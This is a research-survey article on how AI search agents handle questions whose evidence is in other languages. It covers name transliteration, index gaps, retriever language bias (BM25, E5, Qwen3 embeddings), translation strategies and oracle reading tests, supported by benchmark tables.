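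The effect on answers was smaller, at 3.2 points. An agent that gets no results can try another name, so an empty search wastes time but doesn't always stop the agent from finding the answer. For example, the translation service led to more empty searches than the agent's own translations, but also to slightly more correct answers.

Some of the gain may come from how the agent writes its answer. Exact-match accuracy counts an answer only if it is identical to the key after minor clean-up, while a more lenient score counts any answer that contains the key. In a separate comparison, adding the copied names to the training raised the exact score by 2.7 points, from 37.1% to 39.8%, but the lenient score by only 0.7, from 53.2% to 54.0%. If the names had mainly helped the agent find new facts, both scores should have risen by similar amounts. An agent that has seen how Chinese Wikipedia writes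 a singer's name is more likely to give the name in the form used in the key.

The results by language are also mixed evidence that mismatched names are the main problem. If they were, the complete system should help most in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, where an English name almost never matches. Chinese fits this prediction, with an exact score 6.4 points higher than under the strongest earlier method of this kind. But Finnish (5.9) and French (4.8) gained more than Japanese (3.0) and Arabic (2.3). Part of these gains may also come from the complete system's reward for not repeating searches.

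The same project also tested whether agents benefit from having more languages to choose from. The questions were originally in English, and this test used them in eight languages. With access to Wikipedia in English and the language of the question, the earlier method scored 39.2%. With all the available languages, it scored 37.1%, although it could still reach all the same documents. *MARS* went from 39.8% to 40.6%. Extra languages can therefore distract an agent that chooses badly among them, while a better-trained agent does no worse. The differences are small, and the test has some noise. For English questions, "the language of the question" and "the language of the question plus English" are the same collection, yet the earlier method scored 40.6% with the first and 53.6% with the second.

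The questions were originally in English, so they mostly concern subjects that English Wikipedia covers. The lookup in the English edition depends on this coverage. It works for a Depeche Mode song but would return nothing for a valve maker with no English article. The agent would then have to find another page that gives the company's name in both English and Korean, such as an English trade directory or a patent, and copy the Korean name from there. The labour camp question required a similar step, in which the name for a Russian search came from a Latvian page.

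Unlike exact commands, many web search engines correct minor misspellings and recognise common alternative names, so an agent that uses one should get fewer empty results than *MARS* did. But the agent may find it harder to notice when a name is wrong. An exact search for a wrong name returns nothing, which is a sign to try again, whereas a search engine given the wrong Korean name will usually return results about some other company.

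## Which sources exist and which a search tool can reach

A well-worded search can still fail to find a fact. The fact may be published in only one language, so a search in any other language fails. The page may exist but be missing from the search tool's index, so no query returns it. Or the tool may return the page but be unable to read it, because the page requires a login, blocks automated readers, or has the fact in a scan or a video. These failures look much the same to an agent, but changing the search language helps only when the fact is published in another language, and the agent needs a different tool when the page is missing from the index or unreadable.

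### Facts published in one language

The Hiatamadl is a folk dance from Austria and Bavaria. German Wikipedia introduces it as a popular Alpine dance. The introduction in the Bavarian edition adds that the name comes from a tune whose title means "I don't like shepherd girls", and that the dance shares its roots with the straw cutter, a dance once common across Europe.

Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, collected such differences between the Bavarian and German editions of Wikipedia, and between the Cantonese and Mandarin ones. Two annotators wrote 472 questions about facts that appear in the introduction of the smaller edition's article but not in the introduction of the larger edition's. They then searched the rest of the larger edition's article and found no answer to 68.0% of the Cantonese questions and 56.2% of the Bavarian ones.

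These percentages don't measure how common one-language facts are, because the researchers chose articles likely to contain them. They kept only pairs in which the smaller edition had the longer article, about 5% of the Cantonese pairs and 4% of the Bavarian ones. Even then, more than half of the Bavarian articles they inspected were close to direct translations from German. They also compared only the paired articles, so a German website about folk dancing may well explain the name Hiatamadl even though the German article doesn't.

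Sometimes the larger Wikipedia edition has no matching article. Pei and colleagues matched 76% of Cantonese articles to a Mandarin one and 90% of Bavarian articles to a German one. They also cite earlier work that compared English Wikipedia with eight other editions and found that almost half of the non-English articles had no English counterpart.

English Wikipedia also lacks facts that appear in other large editions. *WikiGap* (2025) describes a tool that shows readers of an English article what the French, Russian and Chinese versions add.

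### How much of the web is in each language

Estimates of how much of the web is in each language vary widely because they count different things. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites, so a site with ten pages counts as much as one with ten million. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, a group that studies languages online, gives each language's share of all web pages, though the figures are partly estimated. Common Crawl, which publishes large collections of web pages, records the main language of each page it collects. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl with its number of speakers.

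| Language | Websites | All web pages | Common Crawl pages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5% | 20.1% | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| Chinese | 1.3% | 19.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Spanish | 6.0% | 7.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Russian | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Arabic | 0.6% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Japanese | 4.9% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 1.5% |

Estimates of the Chinese share of the web range from 1.3% to 19.0%. Part of the difference may come from Chinese sites having more pages each, but the share also depends on which sites are counted. When OBDILCI counts only the million most visited sites, the Chinese share of pages falls to 2.8%. It attributes such differences partly to the traffic rankings, which favour European languages.

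The Common Crawl shares describe what its crawler collects. The crawler skips pages that websites ask it not to visit and limits how much it takes from large sites. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in many languages, warns that the collection probably undercounts languages with non-Latin scripts. Common Crawl's coverage also depends on the addresses where the crawl starts. Vaughan (2025), an engineer at Common Crawl, describes a project in which 67 volunteers helped add more than 4,700 addresses of non-English pages.

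These figures don't measure how likely a particular fact is to be available in English. Korean accounts for about 0.9% of both websites and web pages, but whether an agent can find the Korean valve maker's annual report depends on whether its search tool covers the regulator's site.

### Pages missing from the index

Companies and news outlets in China publish articles through public accounts on WeChat, the messaging app. For years, the only outside search engine that covered these articles was Sogou, which belongs to WeChat's owner, Tencent. In 2021, Reuters found that some of the articles had begun to appear on Google and Bing, according to Deccan Herald. Until then, an agent using Google could not have found them with any query. It isn't clear whether they stayed searchable there.

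A Chinese search engine may still miss much of what is published online in China. Sixth Tone, a news site based in Shanghai, reported that WeChat, the social network Weibo and the shopping site Taobao kept Baidu, China's best-known search engine, from indexing their content. Fortune (2021) wrote that Baidu captured "only a tiny slice" of what people in China published online. These reports are several years old, but Search Engine Land still describes Chinese search as divided among several engines and the platforms' own search functions.

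These gaps also limit what tests can measure. *Hunt Globally* selected drugs partly by their local-language Google results, so it may have excluded drugs announced only on platforms that Google doesn't index.

South Korea has its own large search engine, Naver, which also hosts popular blogs and discussion forums. Naver had 55% of the Korean search market in August 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *To Search AI, Text Input Required... Naver's Accessibility Lower than Big Tech*. *Naver AI Search (HyperCLOVA X)* (2026), a guide for publishers, calls Naver's coverage of Korean content "unmatched", but this is one writer's opinion. No study seems to have measured how many Korean pages an agent would miss by using Google or Bing instead.

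A search engine can also index a page but hide it from users in some countries. Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023) found that search engines operating in China, including Microsoft's Bing, returned only results from government and state sources for some politically sensitive queries. So the same query could find an independent report when sent from one country but not from another. Most tests of search agents don't vary the country the search is sent from.

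A language can look almost absent from the web when a crawler misses its pages. *Infini-News* (2026) processed ten years of news articles collected by Common Crawl. The five largest languages each had millions of articles a month. Five languages with few online resources had between ten thousand and a million times fewer, and in some months the crawler found no publisher. Newspapers in those languages may have kept publishing during those months at addresses the crawler didn't have.

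### Pages that a tool can find but not read

The German question about a truck-driving game depends on a remark that a player makes in a YouTube video and on the street shown on screen. A search engine may return the video's page, but an agent that reads only text would get the title, the description and perhaps a transcript, and would not see the street.

*HyperBrowseComp*, which includes this question, has many sources of this kind. About 39% of its questions use video, and 30% use a PDF, a book or a scanned document. It excludes sources that require payment or a login, so it leaves out some of the most common barriers.

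Aji and colleagues tested each model with its built-in search and with Exa, a separate search service that any model can use. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 19.2% with built-in search to 26.7% with Exa, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 31.7% to 22.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 25.5% to 18.2%. Changing the search tool therefore changed which model did best.

But the two setups differ in more than which pages an agent can reach. With Exa, the agent had a separate command that opened a page and returned up to 20,000 characters of text, while with built-in search it had only what the search function returned. Recorded token use also rose from 43.6 million with built-in search to 928.8 million with Exa for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 14.1 million to 663.9 million for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The built-in search totals probably leave out work done inside the search tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash took 129.5 hours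 in total with built-in search and only 22.7 with Exa, although it recorded 47 times as many tokens with Exa.

More text and more tokens can't be the whole explanation, since they should have helped all three models. The results by type of source, converted here from percentages to correct answers, suggest another one:

| Sources needed | Questions | Gemini Flash, built-in | Gemini Flash, Exa | GPT-5.6 Sol, built-in | GPT-5.6 Sol, Exa |
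|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages only | 41 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Video | 165 | 53 | 39 | 32 | 47 |
| PDF, book or scan | 126 | 37 | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Image | 78 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Audio | 45 | 17 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only two correct answers on questions that need ordinary web pages, but it lost 11 of its 17 correct answers on questions that need audio and 17 of 37 on questions that need documents. Much of its overall loss may therefore come from difficulty reading these formats rather than from a smaller search index. However, the groups overlap because one question can need several kinds of source, and the group that needs only ordinary pages is small. Aji and colleagues suggest that Gemini models are closely adapted to Google's services, such as Google Search and YouTube.

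Giving an agent tools for video, audio and scans doesn't guarantee a better score. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 17.7% when run in OWL, a system in which several agents share such tools. Almost a quarter of the runs crashed and counted as wrong, but even among completed runs it scored only 22.7%. It did answer 12 of the 45 audio questions, twice as many as with Exa.

The search tool also affects comparisons between models in a single language. On the 35 Korean questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash answered nine correctly with built-in search and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one. With Exa, each answered five correctly. The gap with built-in search may therefore have come more from the search tools than from how well the models handle Korean.

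In Telugu, Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 12 correct answers out of 34 to four when it switched to Exa. Poor coverage of Telugu sources could explain part of the drop, but GPT-5.6 Sol answered 11 of the same questions correctly with Exa, so Exa could probably find useful evidence for at least some of the questions that Gemini missed.

### Daily news in six languages

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models with built-in search on news published the same day. For 14 days in February 2026, they took articles from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Local journalists write for these services, so the articles aren't translations of one English feed. Gemini 3 Flash turned each day's articles into 25 questions per service, written in the article's language with five answer choices. The six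 models each answered all 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 answers in total.

The models averaged 79.3% on the Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% on each of the other five sets. All six models did worst in Hindi. But French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were within 2.4 points of English, so the study doesn't show a general penalty for languages other than English. The multiple-choice format raises the scores. When the researchers removed the answer options for one day's questions, average accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points.

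Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant or sufficient source | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| Misread the correct source | 3.3% |
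| Confused dates or dropped a qualification | 3.3% |

Suzgun and colleagues count the first two rows as retrieval errors, and together these make up 71.5% of the total. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered from English sources, which put the share at 10–12%.

The 71.5% includes pages missing from the index and pages that blocked the search tool, but also poor queries and pages that the tool ranked too low, so it doesn't measure how often the search tool could not reach the evidence. The labels are also uncertain, because all three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

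Comparing scores with and without search gives better evidence of a search problem in Hindi. Without search, the models answered about 60% of the Hindi questions correctly, roughly the same share as in English. Search raised GPT-5's score by 31 points on the English questions but only 15 on the Hindi ones. If poor understanding of Hindi explained the gap, the models should have done worse in Hindi without search too.

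The reason search helps less in Hindi is less clear. The researchers point out that models answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. But English Wikipedia made up only 3.1% of those citations, compared with 2.2% for Aaj Tak, the most cited Hindi outlet. English Wikipedia was also among the three most cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, which the models answered almost as well as English ones.

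The number of Hindi pages on popular sites may matter more. OBDILCI estimates that Hindi has over three times as many web pages as Turkish, but that Turkish has more than twice as many as Hindi on the million most visited sites. Of the six languages, Hindi has the smallest share on those sites, which fits the results, though six languages are too few to establish a pattern.

Two features of the study may also widen the Hindi gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the models did worse on these in every language. The researchers also sent all their searches from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English results, so a user in Delhi might get better answers.

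The BBC tells many AI crawlers not to read its pages. In the same study, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Suzgun and colleagues think these differences partly reflect which companies respect the BBC's restrictions. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, presumably because other outlets had reported the same facts. A block matters more when the fact is published nowhere else, as with the valve maker's list of customers. The BBC is only one publisher, and no study seems to have compared how often websites in different countries block AI agents.

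### Measuring what a tool can reach

Researchers could measure access directly by having native speakers use the agent's own search tool, with the same regional settings and the same limits on results and page length. They would start from questions with a known evidence page and make three checks:

1. Open the page in an ordinary browser to confirm that it still exists and contains the fact.
2. Search for its exact title and distinctive phrases with the agent's tool, to see whether the page is in the index.
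3. Open it with the agent's tool and check whether the returned text includes the fact.

The speakers would then look for other pages with the same fact, because an agent doesn't need one particular source.

Suppose an agent fails 50 of 100 Korean questions. For 10 of the 50, a Korean speaker can't get the search tool to return any page with the answer. For another 12, the tool returns a page but leaves out the part with the answer. For the remaining 28, the speaker finds the answer with the same tool, so the agent could have too. Access problems would account for at most 22 of the 50 failures. Researchers should run the same checks on the questions the agent got right. If the evidence is often out of reach there too, the agent must have another way to get the answer, such as memory.

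The human test in *HyperBrowseComp* comes closest to this, but the participants used the ordinary web, where they could watch videos and look at maps. Their correct answers show that people could reach the evidence, but the model's tool may not have been able to.

A partial check would need neither native speakers nor an agent to choose search words. The question writers recorded each source's address and where the evidence appears in it, such as a page number or a moment in a video. Researchers could give those addresses to Exa's page-opening command, count how often the returned text contains the evidence, and compare the rates for Korean, Telugu and German.

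## How search tools match an English query to a page in another language

An agent may never see a page that is indexed and easy to read, because the retriever ranks it too low. In XBCP, each search returns five results, so the agent misses a page ranked sixth unless a later search returns it. An English query puts Korean and Japanese pages at a disadvantage in this ranking, and the size of the disadvantage depends mostly on the retriever.

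### Matching by shared words

BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long documents get a penalty because they contain more words of every kind. The score of document d for query q is a sum over the query words t:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ [f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length of d ÷ average length)]

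Here f is the number of times t occurs in d, and k₁ and b are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF(t), the weight for rarity, equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain t.

Suppose an agent looking for the Korean valve maker's main customer searches for "Saebyeol largest customer" in a collection of 100,000 documents. "Largest" occurs in 5,000 of them, "customer" in 2,000 and "Saebyeol" in none. Two of the documents, both of average length, are:

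- An English article about a valve maker in Texas. It contains "largest" once, which adds 3.0 × 1 = 3.0, and "customer" twice, which adds 3.9 × 1.375 = 5.4. Its score is 8.4.
- A Japanese trade article with the answer. It begins セビョル精密の最大の取引先は ("Saebyeol Precision's largest customer is"). It contains none of the three query words, so its score is 0.

The Japanese article would have come first if it had given the company's name just once in Latin letters. A word that occurs in one document out of 100,000 has a weight of 11.1, which is more than the English article's total score. BM25 can therefore find some foreign pages, but only through names and numbers. *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) found that BM25's top 100 results were mostly in the language of the query.

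### Matching by meaning

A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn each document into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often 768 or 1,024 of them. It does this once, in advance. When a query arrives, the network turns that into a vector too, and the retriever ranks documents by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The query and the document don't need to share any words, as long as the network gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

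Networks learn to do this across languages from matched examples. Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, describe a typical method. They take a foreign passage, the English query it answers, and a batch of other queries that it doesn't answer. Training then reduces

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) ÷ (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ]

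where s⁺ is the passage's similarity to the right query and each s⁻ is its similarity to a wrong one. The loss falls as the right pair moves together and the wrong pairs move apart.

A model trained on text in many languages still needs training in matching text across languages to search well. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) tested XLM-R, a general model trained on text in 100 languages, on 7,433 passages in 14 languages. The right passage was among its first 100 results for 1.6% of queries, about the same as picking passages at random. Training on pairs of translated sentences raised this to 68.0%, and training on matched queries and documents raised it to 77.1%. Nomic, a retriever already trained for search across languages, scored 88.6% before the extra training and did not improve with it.

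Even after such training, a vector can encode a text's language as well as its meaning. For example, a simplified vector might have three numbers. The first stands for Saebyeol's customers, the second for other companies' customers, and the third for the language, with English at 0 and Japanese at 1.

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| English query about Saebyeol's customers | (1, 0, 0) | |
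| English article about the Texas firm | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 |
| Japanese article with the answer | (1, 0, 1) | 0.71 |

The Japanese article matches the query's meaning perfectly but ranks below the Texas one because of the third number. If every Japanese page has the same shift in that number, they all lose similarity to every English query.

### Five retrievers in XBCP

Lu and colleagues tested BM25 and four dense retrievers on the translated BrowseComp-Plus evidence. The table shows the evidence recall of the agent GPT-OSS-120B with four of these five retrievers. The last column excludes the questions whose evidence stayed in English and is calculated from the published results for each language.

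| Retriever | Original documents | One evidence language per question | Same, without the English group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.2% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Multilingual-E5-large | 25.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Arctic-Embed-L-2.0 | 43.7% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 48.2% | 28.9% | 26.9% |

The fifth, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, did almost as well as its larger relative, with 45.6% on the original documents and 28.5% after translation.

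BM25 did badly, as expected, but so did Multilingual-E5-large, even though its developers trained it on a very large set of multilingual text pairs. With E5, the agent found 34.3% of the evidence in the English group and between 1.5% and 7.1% in each of the other eleven languages. A retriever's multilingual label is therefore weak evidence that it will handle an English query well when the answer is in Korean.

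These figures depend on both the retriever and the agent, because the agent chooses the queries and can search again after a poor result. A stronger agent finds more evidence with a weak retriever. Using BM25 on the translated documents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 18.5% of the evidence, more than twice as much as GPT-OSS-120B, but it had found 51.1% with the original documents.

### Why E5 failed

The shift in the example above also occurs in real retrievers, and it is large in E5. In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) searched a collection in which every passage exists in 14 languages, so each query has 14 correct results. For one English query, ten of E5's first 14 results were unrelated English passages.

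They measured the shift using 533,000 English passages and their translations. They subtracted each English passage's vector from its translation's vector and averaged the differences for each language. They then subtracted a language's average shift, or a fixed fraction of it, from the vector of every document in that language. In the example, subtracting the whole shift changes the Japanese article's vector to (1, 0, 0) and moves the article to the top of the ranking.

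Across four test collections, correcting for the constant shift raised the share of correct non-English documents in E5's first 20 results from 54.0% to 69.4%. For the smallest Qwen3 retriever, the share rose only from 69.1% to 69.8%. The shift thus accounts for a good part of E5's trouble but very little of Qwen3's. The larger Qwen3 retriever loses 40% of its recall in XBCP, probably for other reasons. Nobody appears to have applied the correction to E5 in XBCP, which would require no training and would show how much of the collapse comes from the shift.

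Another test from the same group, *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), measures language preference directly. It checks how often a retriever ranks the version of a passage in the query's language above the eleven versions in other languages. A retriever with no language preference would do so about 8% of the time. E5 did so 99.9% of the time, BM25 98.8%, Arctic-Embed 78.6% and Qwen3-Embedding-8B 76.5%.

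The two retrievers above 98% are the two whose performance collapsed in XBCP. However, this comparison covers only four retrievers, and the order changes in a larger test with 122 languages, where E5's rate was 62.8% and Qwen3's was 73.2%. A preference for the query's language is useful when a page exists in several languages, since the user can probably read that version, but it does harm when the only page with the answer is in another language, as in XBCP.

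### English, or the language of the query?

Researchers disagree about whether retrievers favour English or the language of the query. If retrievers favour the query's language, an agent that searches in Korean will see Korean pages ranked higher, but if they favour English, English pages may still rank above the Korean ones.

Hong and colleagues argue that search models are biased towards English. They mixed English documents with their translations into one other language, so each query had two correct results, and recorded how far down the list the second one appeared. With the smaller E5-base model, its average position was 651 for Chinese queries and 53 for English queries in the same collection. After the researchers trained the model on 2,800 examples, these figures fell to 23 and 17.

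The measure doesn't record which of the two correct documents came last, so the result at position 651 doesn't establish that English pages pushed that document down. In the *MLAIRE* test, which used the same passages, E5-base ranked the version in the query's language first 99.7% of the time. With a Chinese query, the document at position 651 was therefore probably the English one, ranked below irrelevant Chinese pages.

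In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) also doubt that retrievers are biased towards English. English Wikipedia held 73% of the known evidence in the test collection they examined, so a retriever that found the right pages would seem to favour English. After adjusting for this and for other differences, such as how much text each language has, they concluded that retrievers mainly favour documents in the query's language. Their figures support this only in part. The query's language ranked first for English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese queries, but English still ranked first for French, Italian and Spanish queries, and Japanese ranked narrowly above Korean for Korean queries.

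XBCP can't settle the question, since all its questions are in English and both explanations predict the same disadvantage for foreign pages.

### Which languages lose most

The next table shows evidence recall by language for the agents Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both using Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The last column gives the annotators' scores for translation accuracy, out of 5.

| Evidence language | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Translation accuracy |
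|---|---|---|---|
| English (not translated) | 49.2% | 75.4% | |
| Spanish | 39.9% | 63.8% | 4.87 |
| German | 37.0% | 70.5% | 4.74 |
| French | 35.2% | 58.6% | 4.82 |
| Portuguese | 29.4% | 60.5% | 4.89 |
| Chinese | 27.9% | 56.9% | 4.82 |
| Swahili | 23.7% | 51.3% | 4.52 |
| Wolof | 20.5% | 42.7% | 4.18 |
| Korean | 17.7% | 47.0% | 4.46 |
| Yoruba | 15.4% | 44.2% | 4.12 |
| Zulu | 12.4% | 34.4% | 4.10 |
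| Japanese | 12.3% | 40.1% | 4.44 |

Each row covers a different set of 69 or 70 questions, so chance and question difficulty both affect their order. For 69 questions with an average recall of p, the standard error is at most √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 69). For Spanish with Qwen3.6, this maximum is 5.9 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 28% to 52%. For Japanese, the range is roughly 5% to 20%. The true ranges are somewhat narrower because an agent often finds part of the evidence for a question.

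The difference between Spanish and Japanese is therefore too large to be chance in the sampling of questions. The differences between Swahili and Japanese and between German and Swahili could be chance. The agreement between the two agents doesn't help much to rule this out, because both received the same questions in each language. If the Japanese group happened to get hard questions, both would do badly. Lu and colleagues could check this from their existing results by calculating how much evidence each group of questions yielded when the documents were still in English.

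Differences in script explain the BM25 results well. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, BM25 found 0.7% to 6.2% of the evidence in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and 11.8% to 24.8% in the languages that use the Latin alphabet. It did best in Yoruba, ahead of German and French, presumably because many names in the Yoruba translations kept their English spelling.

Script explains only part of the dense retriever's results. Zulu and Yoruba rank near the bottom even though they use the Latin alphabet, while Chinese does about as well as Portuguese. The amount of training text would explain this better, since developers have little text in Zulu or Wolof and a great deal in Chinese. No published breakdown of Qwen's training data is available here, but Park and colleagues report that the training data for BGE-M3, another multilingual retriever, is 43.9% English and 20.5% Chinese.

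Neither explanation alone accounts for Japanese, which has plenty of text online, but the two may combine. Japanese spells foreign names by sound, so the retriever has to match "Dupont" with デュポン, and BrowseComp questions depend heavily on obscure names that didn't appear in both forms in its training data. Similarity between languages may also matter. Goworek and colleagues found that even Nomic, their strongest retriever, did better when the query and document languages belonged to related families, with rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.74 on three datasets.

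Translation quality also follows the pattern closely. The five languages with translation accuracy scores above 4.7 all have a recall above 27% with Qwen3.6, and the six with lower scores are all below 24%. But poor translation may not be the cause. A language with little training text is likely to get both worse translations and worse vectors, so low accuracy scores and low recall would occur together even if translation errors had no effect on retrieval. Each language was also scored by different annotators, so the scores may not be fully comparable. Testing on pages that native speakers wrote in Yoruba or Japanese would separate the effect of translation errors from that of worse vectors.

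### Adding the agent's reasoning to the query

An agent's reasoning usually describes what it is looking for in much more detail than its short query does. Before searching for "Saebyeol largest customer", the agent may have described the company as a Korean maker of ship valves and written that it needs a list of buyers from an annual report. Lu and colleagues tried adding this reasoning to each query before passing it to the retriever. They borrowed the idea from AgentIR, a project that trains a retriever to use such reasoning, but left their own retriever unchanged.

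| Documents (GPT-OSS-20B) | Recall, query only | Recall, with reasoning | Accuracy, query only | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9% | 47.8% | 32.9% | 36.1% |
| Multilingual | 24.6% | 27.6% | 12.1% | 14.1% |
| Cross-lingual | 24.0% | 27.0% | 11.9% | 14.6% |

Recall rose by 4.9 points on the original documents and by about 3 points on the translated ones, with slightly fewer searches. The researchers take the smaller gain as a sign that the method doesn't solve the language problem. The relative gains are about equal, however, at 11% on the original documents and 12% to 13% on the translated ones. Better queries seem to help in any language, so they leave the gap between languages about the same. Each figure comes from a single run, but recall improved in all three conditions.

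The added reasoning may help a dense retriever by making the topic clearer, but it helps little with a Japanese or Korean name unless the agent has already seen that name and written it down.

### Translating before the search

The older solution is to translate either the query or the documents so that both are in the same language, then use an ordinary retriever. *Bridging Language Gaps*, a 2025 survey by Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, compares the two options. Translating the query takes little computing and can be done during the search, but a short query gives the translator little context. Translating the documents takes far more computing, but the surrounding text makes the right meaning clearer.

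In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval*, Zuo, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on European newspaper articles and on African news and blog passages. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting relevant documents near the top. The two columns use different scoring formulas, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Method | European languages | African languages |
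|---|---|---|
| BM25 with translated queries | 0.297 | 0.146 |
| BM25 with translated documents | 0.308 | 0.285 |
| Multilingual-E5-large, no translation | 0.181 | 0.327 |
| Best dense retriever, no translation | 0.323 | 0.392 |

Translating the documents almost doubled BM25's score on the African passages compared with translating the queries. On the European articles, the two averages were close, but the results varied widely by language pair. For English queries and German documents, BM25 scored 0.207 with translated queries and 0.485 with translated documents, while translated queries did better for several other pairs. The best dense retriever was NV-Embed-v2 for the European languages and BGE-M3 for the African ones.

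E5 came second among the five dense retrievers on the African passages, even though it failed almost completely on Swahili and Yoruba in XBCP. Each collection in this test contained documents in only one language, so no English pages competed with the right answer. The contrast is further evidence that E5 can match an English query to a Swahili page reasonably well, but fails when the collection also contains English pages that can outrank the Swahili page.

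Translating documents helps dense retrievers less, though the effect is hard to predict. Goworek and colleagues conclude that it helps them little, and Nomic's scores changed by only a few points, from a gain of 3.6 to a loss of 4.4. But E5's score rose from 77.5% to 94.7% on one dataset and fell from 48.3% to 19.5% on another. In the first dataset, the "translations" were the original English passages, so the gain shows what perfect translation could achieve.

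Translating a query helps most when it is translated into the language of the evidence. Park and colleagues translated questions into English for a test whose evidence is mostly in English. The share of evidence found in the first 50 results rose from 15.6% to 24.8% for Korean questions and from 16.5% to 26.5% for Chinese ones. An agent with an English question and Korean evidence would need to translate the question into Korean, and getting a name wrong in translation can ruin the query.

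Some search systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the first results to improve the ranking. When Zuo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reorder the best retriever's top 100 African-language passages, the score rose from 0.392 to 0.493, and to 0.511 when GPT-4.1 read English translations. A perfect order would have scored 0.754, and reordering cannot recover a passage outside the top 100. Rerankers may also favor certain languages. In *All Languages Matter* (2026), about 60% of the documents that one reranker selected were in English or the language of the query, although this could partly reflect which languages the relevant documents were in.

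An agent on the open web doesn't control the index, so it can't have the pages translated in advance and can only translate its queries. Lu and colleagues don't report a test in which the agents had to search in the language of the evidence, so it isn't known how much of the lost recall this would restore.

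## How well agents read, use and cite evidence in another language

Agents answer fewer questions correctly when the documents are in another language, even if they start with every supporting document. Better searching therefore can't recover the whole loss in accuracy.

### The oracle test

A wrong answer in an oracle test means the agent misread a document, combined the facts wrongly, or wrote the answer in a form the grader rejected. Lu and colleagues ran this test on three of their four main agents, leaving out DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last three rows of the table combine their published results for individual languages.

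| Supporting documents | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 90.4% | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| One language per question | 77.6% | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| French, German, Portuguese, Spanish | 88.8% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 68.3% | 76.4% | 83.7% |
| Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba, Zulu | 69.9% | 81.8% | 87.3% |

The agents lost 12.8, 9.4 and 4.7 points when the documents were translated. With documents in the four European languages, they did about as well as with the English originals. Nearly all of the loss came from the other seven languages, and every agent did worst in Japanese. Harder questions are unlikely to explain the Japanese result. Qwen3.6 got 51 of the 830 questions wrong with the original documents. At that rate, it would get about four of the 69 questions with Japanese documents wrong, but it got 18 wrong.

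The spelling of names may explain much of the pattern. GPT-OSS-120B answered 87.0% of the questions correctly with Yoruba documents and only 77.1% with Chinese ones, although it was surely trained on far more Chinese text. The annotators also rated the Chinese translations much higher than the Yoruba ones. But Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, and many names in the Yoruba translations seem to have kept their English spelling. With a Chinese or Japanese document, the agent may understand every sentence and still have to guess how an obscure surname is spelled in English.

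### Is switching between languages the problem?

The agents in the oracle test were given instructions and a question in English but documents in another language. Switching between the two languages might itself cause errors. Lu and colleagues tested this by putting the instructions and the question into the language of the documents.

| Instructions and question | Documents | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
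|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 90.4% | 94.7% |
| English | Evidence language | 77.6% | 85.3% |
| Evidence language | Evidence language | 71.7% | 79.9% |

Translating the prompt lowered accuracy by another 5.9 points for the smaller model and 5.4 for the larger one. Accuracy should have recovered if switching between languages were the main cause. The researchers conclude that these models follow instructions more reliably in English, and that translating the prompt does not solve the problem.

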